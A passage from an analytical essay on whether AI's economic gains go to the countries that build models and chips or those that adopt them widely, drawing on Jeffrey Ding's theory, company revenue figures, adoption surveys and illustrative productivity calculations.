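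Organisation is probably the longest-lasting advantage, because each force has to learn for itself which answers to trust and how to act on them. But the state with the best models doesn't automatically have that advantage. If American officials need four hours on government systems for work that takes 20 minutes outside them, a smaller force with a well-installed open-weight model could get more out of AI than the Americans do.

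## Turning models into economic advantage

Companies, like armed forces, gain little from a model until people change how they work. So it matters whether the economic gains from AI go mainly to the countries that build models and chips or to the countries that use them.

### Two theories of technology and national power

In the older theory, a state gets ahead by dominating the newest industries, which political scientists call leading sectors. Its companies invent first, earn near-monopoly profits, and spend part of them on staying ahead. By this logic, the United States gains from AI because other countries have to buy chips and models from American companies.

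Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues against this theory in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the steam engine, keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other inventions more useful. Ding thinks such a technology benefits the country that adopts it most widely, even if another country invented it.

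The theories also differ on timing and policy. FAI's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), a review of the book, explains that the older theory predicts the largest gains soon after an invention and implies that governments should support brilliant researchers. Ding expects the gains decades later and favours training many ordinary engineers. For language models, these engineers would connect existing models to a hospital's records or a factory's ordering system, which takes different skills from training a frontier model. If adoption takes 20 years, a seven-month lag in models is only about 3 percent of that time.

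### Ding's historical cases

Britain had the spinning jenny and the water frame decades before its productivity rose sharply. Ding attributes the later rise to the spread of machinery and factories through many industries, helped by mechanics' institutes that taught engineering in evening lectures. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the chemical industry, but American companies applied basic chemical processes more widely. They also spread machine tools and interchangeable parts, and the United States became the most productive large economy.

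Japan is the most useful case because the older theory predicts the wrong result. In the 1980s Japanese companies led in consumer electronics and parts of the semiconductor industry, yet Japan did not overtake the United States. Ding argues that this was because American companies outside the computer industry made more use of computers and American universities trained more software engineers.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects several criticisms of Ding's theory and his reply. Daniel Drezner objects that the theory explains the past but can't identify the next general-purpose technology in advance. Ding answers that researchers can get some warning, for example by counting how many different kinds of patent mention a technology. The objection is much weaker for AI, because people already use it in programming, science and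 office work. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise a more damaging objection, that Ding doesn't specify beforehand which training institutions will work. Ding concedes this. Without such a test, it is too easy to credit a country's success to whatever schools it had.

David Kang argues that Japan was too small to catch up. Ding replies that in the early 1990s Japan's output per person reached about 85 percent of the American level and its total output 71 percent. Those two figures must use different prices, because Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so at 85 percent of American output per person its economy would have been a little over 40 percent as large. The 71 percent probably reflects the strong yen of the time. Kang is therefore right that Japan was unlikely to become the larger economy, but population doesn't explain why its productivity stopped catching up.

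Competition might help determine whether a country turns a new technology into economic advantage. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, points out that Japanese car workers were 17 percent more productive than American ones by 1980, and that about two-thirds of Japanese research and development went into better production processes. That focus worked well for cars but less well for software, where nobody knew which products would succeed and the United States had more companies trying. American competition policy helped those companies by opening markets that IBM and AT&T had controlled. If Frey is right, training more engineers will achieve little where a few protected companies employ them all. Three industrial revolutions are too few cases to distinguish Frey's explanation from Ding's.

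### What the producers earn

Nvidia looks like a company in a leading sector. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives a net profit of $65.3 billion and a gross margin of 74.8 percent, so production cost about a quarter of what customers paid.

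Four such quarters would bring a profit of about $260 billion, or 0.8 percent of US output, assuming output of roughly $32 trillion a year. But most of the companies that buy Nvidia's chips are probably American, so the profit on those sales comes from other American companies. If a third of the profit comes from abroad, the gain relative to other countries is about $87 billion, or 0.27 percent of US output. Nvidia also pays Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory makers for some of the production.

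The assumption of a third is based on Anthropic, which earned about that share of its 2025 revenue outside the United States, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). Anthropic's total sales grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026). Sales were $17.0 billion in July to September 2026 alone.

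Anthropic nevertheless made an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter, because of a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without the charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8 percent of revenue, so suppliers still collect much of what its customers pay. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) lists about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

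Cloud companies also take a share. Amazon and Google handled 47 percent of Anthropic's sales in 2025 and kept about 16 cents of each dollar, according to 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. This split matters to Anthropic's shareholders but makes little difference to the United States, because all three companies are American.

It is less certain that the profits will last. Woodward and Rogoyski recall a Google memo, leaked in 2023, which argued that no developer had a "moat", or durable protection against competitors. Nvidia's position seems safer, because competitors can't download its chips. However, the US government has limited what Nvidia may sell to China, and secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that the company's forecast for the next quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre chips there. The United States is giving up some of the profit from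 a leading sector to hold down China's computing power.

### How widely countries use AI

Victor Seow, a historian of technology who also reviewed Ding's book, asks what counts as successful adoption, and by whose measure. The available figures differ so much that this is a practical problem:

| Place | Share using AI | What the source counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | about 25% | Businesses, in Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 |
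| European Union | 20% | Businesses with ten or more employees in 2025 (Eurostat) |
| Denmark | 42% | The same |
| United Kingdom | about 23% | Businesses in September 2025 (Office for National Statistics) |
| China | 36.5% | People who had used generative AI by June 2025 (CNNIC, a government body) |
| China | about 16% | Working-age people using generative AI in late 2025 (Microsoft) |
| United States | about 28% | The same |
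| United Arab Emirates | 64% | The same |

The American business figure is about a year newer than the European ones, so it doesn't show that the United States is ahead. The two Chinese figures are from the same year, but one is twice the other. Microsoft bases its estimate partly on data from its own products, which few people in China use for AI, so its figure for China is probably too low. If CNNIC's figure is more accurate, a larger share of people used generative AI in China than in the United States. Neither source shows how many Chinese companies have changed the way they work.

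The Census survey counts a firm as using AI whether one employee drafts emails with a chatbot or the whole firm runs on agents. Anthropic's sales suggest that heavy use is still rare. Rijo reports that more than 11,900 customers worldwide spent at least $100,000 with the company in a year. If a quarter of the roughly six million US firms with employees use AI, that is 1.5 million firms, and those customers would make up less than 1 percent of them even if all were American. Some heavy users may buy from other developers. But customers' spending on Claude has grown about ninefold in a year, while the share of firms using AI has risen gradually. Use therefore seems to be deepening faster than it is spreading, though in Ding's theory the economic advantage comes from how widely a technology spreads.

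McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37 percent of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. That is higher than the Census figure for American businesses that use AI at all, which is only 25 percent, because McKinsey surveys managers around the world, many of them at large companies, while most of the firms in the Census figure are small. A tiny effect counts the same as a large one in McKinsey's survey, and the managers are estimating what their profits would have been without AI.

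### Why a productivity effect is hard to see

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before. The figure reflects everything that changes output per hour, including better machines, workers moving between industries, and employers cutting hours before sales fall.

A rough calculation shows how large AI's part could be:

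share of all hours saved = share of firms using AI × share of their hours spent on suitable work × share of that time saved

Suppose the 25 percent of firms that use AI employ a quarter of all workers, and that models help with 20 percent of those workers' hours and save 30 percent of that time. The economy then saves 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 1.5 percent of its hours. If this saving built up evenly over three years, it would add half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. That is a large contribution, but growth often changes by more than half a point for other reasons. Productivity growth of 2.1 percent was near the bottom of the range for the previous two years, although more businesses were using AI.

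Building data centres also makes the figures harder to interpret, because it adds to output whether or not the finished centres make anyone else more productive. Reorganisation, by contrast, makes productivity look too low at first. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, point out that a company's staff may spend months redesigning its work around a new technology. The statistics count their hours at once, but the benefits appear later, when productivity looks too high.

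Studies of individual workplaces can separate AI's effect better because some staff get a tool before others. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant let about 5,000 customer-support workers resolve 15 percent more problems an hour. But in a survey of Danish workers by Humlum and Vestergaard, chatbots saved users an average of only about 3 percent of their working time, since most jobs include a lot of work that chatbots don't help with. The calculation above assumes twice that saving in firms that use AI. This may be reasonable for newer models, but nobody has shown it for a whole economy.

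In 1987 the economist Robert Solow complained that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth picked up in the 1990s. Ding's theory predicts such a delay, so the figures for 2026 neither refute it nor yet support it.

### Who keeps the gains

Suppose a model does work worth $100 to a foreign company and the developer charges $10. The developer's country gets $10 of revenue, some of which goes on chips and electricity, and the customer's country keeps the other $90. Cheap open-weight models reduce the developer's share even when customers don't use them, because a closed model that is only slightly better can't charge much more. Strong competition between developers would therefore make Ding's theory a better guide than the leading-sector theory.

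Countries with the same model can get different amounts of work from it, depending on how much computing power they have. A company that runs thousands of agents all day needs far more than a clerk who asks a chatbot a few questions a day. Even Anthropic ran short in the third quarter of 2026, when it spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, at significantly higher prices than under its long-term ones. A country without enough chips would have to rent capacity abroad or use its agents only for the most valuable jobs. This favours the United States, which has about seven times as much computing power as China.

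The most durable gains probably come from changes inside companies. Early electric factories often replaced the steam engine with one large motor and left everything else as it was. They gained much more after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building, which took American industry until the 1920s. For an insurer adopting a language model, the equivalent might be putting its claims records in order, deciding which claims the model may settle, and retraining the staff who used to settle them. The insurer's records then become more valuable, and a competitor can't download them. But each company has to do this for itself, so one insurer's success doesn't raise a whole country's productivity.

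Models could also weaken Ding's case for engineers. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might drive its own spread by replacing workers. Woodward and Rogoyski note that people with little or no programming skill can already create software with frontier models, but that much of it is poor and brings security problems into company systems. For now, models seem to shift engineers' work from writing code to checking it more than they remove the need for engineers.

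Regulation can slow adoption, for example by restricting what a hospital may do with patients' data. But it can't be the main reason adoption differs within Europe. Denmark and Romania are both subject to EU law on AI and data, yet about 5 percent of Romanian businesses used AI in 2025, compared with 42 percent of Danish ones. Frey worries more about governments that protect established companies. Frey argues that in China, licences, credit and contracts go to companies with good political connections, while in the United States, large companies lobby for rules that smaller ones can't afford to follow. Either practice would leave fewer companies free to find uses for models.

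### An old model used widely against a new one used narrowly

The same calculation can compare two imaginary countries, each with a $4 trillion economy. In the narrow adopter, 25 percent of firms use the newest model, as in the US Census figure. In the wide adopter, 60 percent of firms use a model that is a year old. Fortune reports a share of more than 60 percent among American computing and publishing firms, so the wide adopter is like a country where every industry adopts AI as readily as those two. In both countries, models help with 20 percent of hours at the firms that use them, or 5 percent of all hours in the narrow adopter and 12 percent in the wide one.

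Assume that the newest model saves 30 percent of the time on this work and the year-old one saves 20 percent. Each new year's model saves another 10 points. The wide adopter moves up one model a year but reaches no more firms, while the narrow adopter extends its use by one percentage point of all hours a year:

| | Hours saved, wide adopter | Hours saved, narrow adopter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First year | 12% × 20% = 2.4% | 5% × 30% = 1.5% |
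| Second year | 12% × 30% = 3.6% | 6% × 40% = 2.4% |
| Third year | 12% × 40% = 4.8% | 7% × 50% = 3.5% |

If people use the saved hours to produce more at the same rate, the wide adopter's output rises by 2.5 percent in the first year and the narrow adopter's by 1.5 percent, a difference of about $37 billion. Wide adoption also costs more because more firms have to retrain staff and rebuild their systems. If the extra cost were 1 percent of output in the first year, it would cancel that year's advantage but not the advantage in later years.

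The result depends mostly on how much better the newest model is. In the first year the wide adopter covers 2.4 times as many hours, so the newest model would have to save 2.4 times as much time per hour, or 48 percent instead of 20, for the two countries to gain equally. That seems unlikely for answering customers or summarising documents, but quite possible for long programming projects. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so a model that is a year newer can handle tasks about 4.5 times as long. The older model might save no time on a project it can't finish.

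A narrow adopter that also builds the models or chips earns money from abroad. On the assumption used earlier, the foreign part of Nvidia's profit would be about 0.27 percent of United States output, compared with the wide adopter's first-year advantage of 0.9 percent. Other American chip, cloud and model companies would add to these foreign earnings, but a country as large as the United States probably still has more to gain from using AI widely than from selling it.

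A small producer, however, can gain more from selling AI hardware than from using models. Taiwan's economy grew by more than 7 percent in 2025, largely because of exports of AI chips and servers, and Taiwanese companies could hardly have gained as much in one year by using language models. But Taiwan would lose those earnings if its customers found another supplier, whereas a company that has learned to work with models can change model providers and keep most of what it learned.
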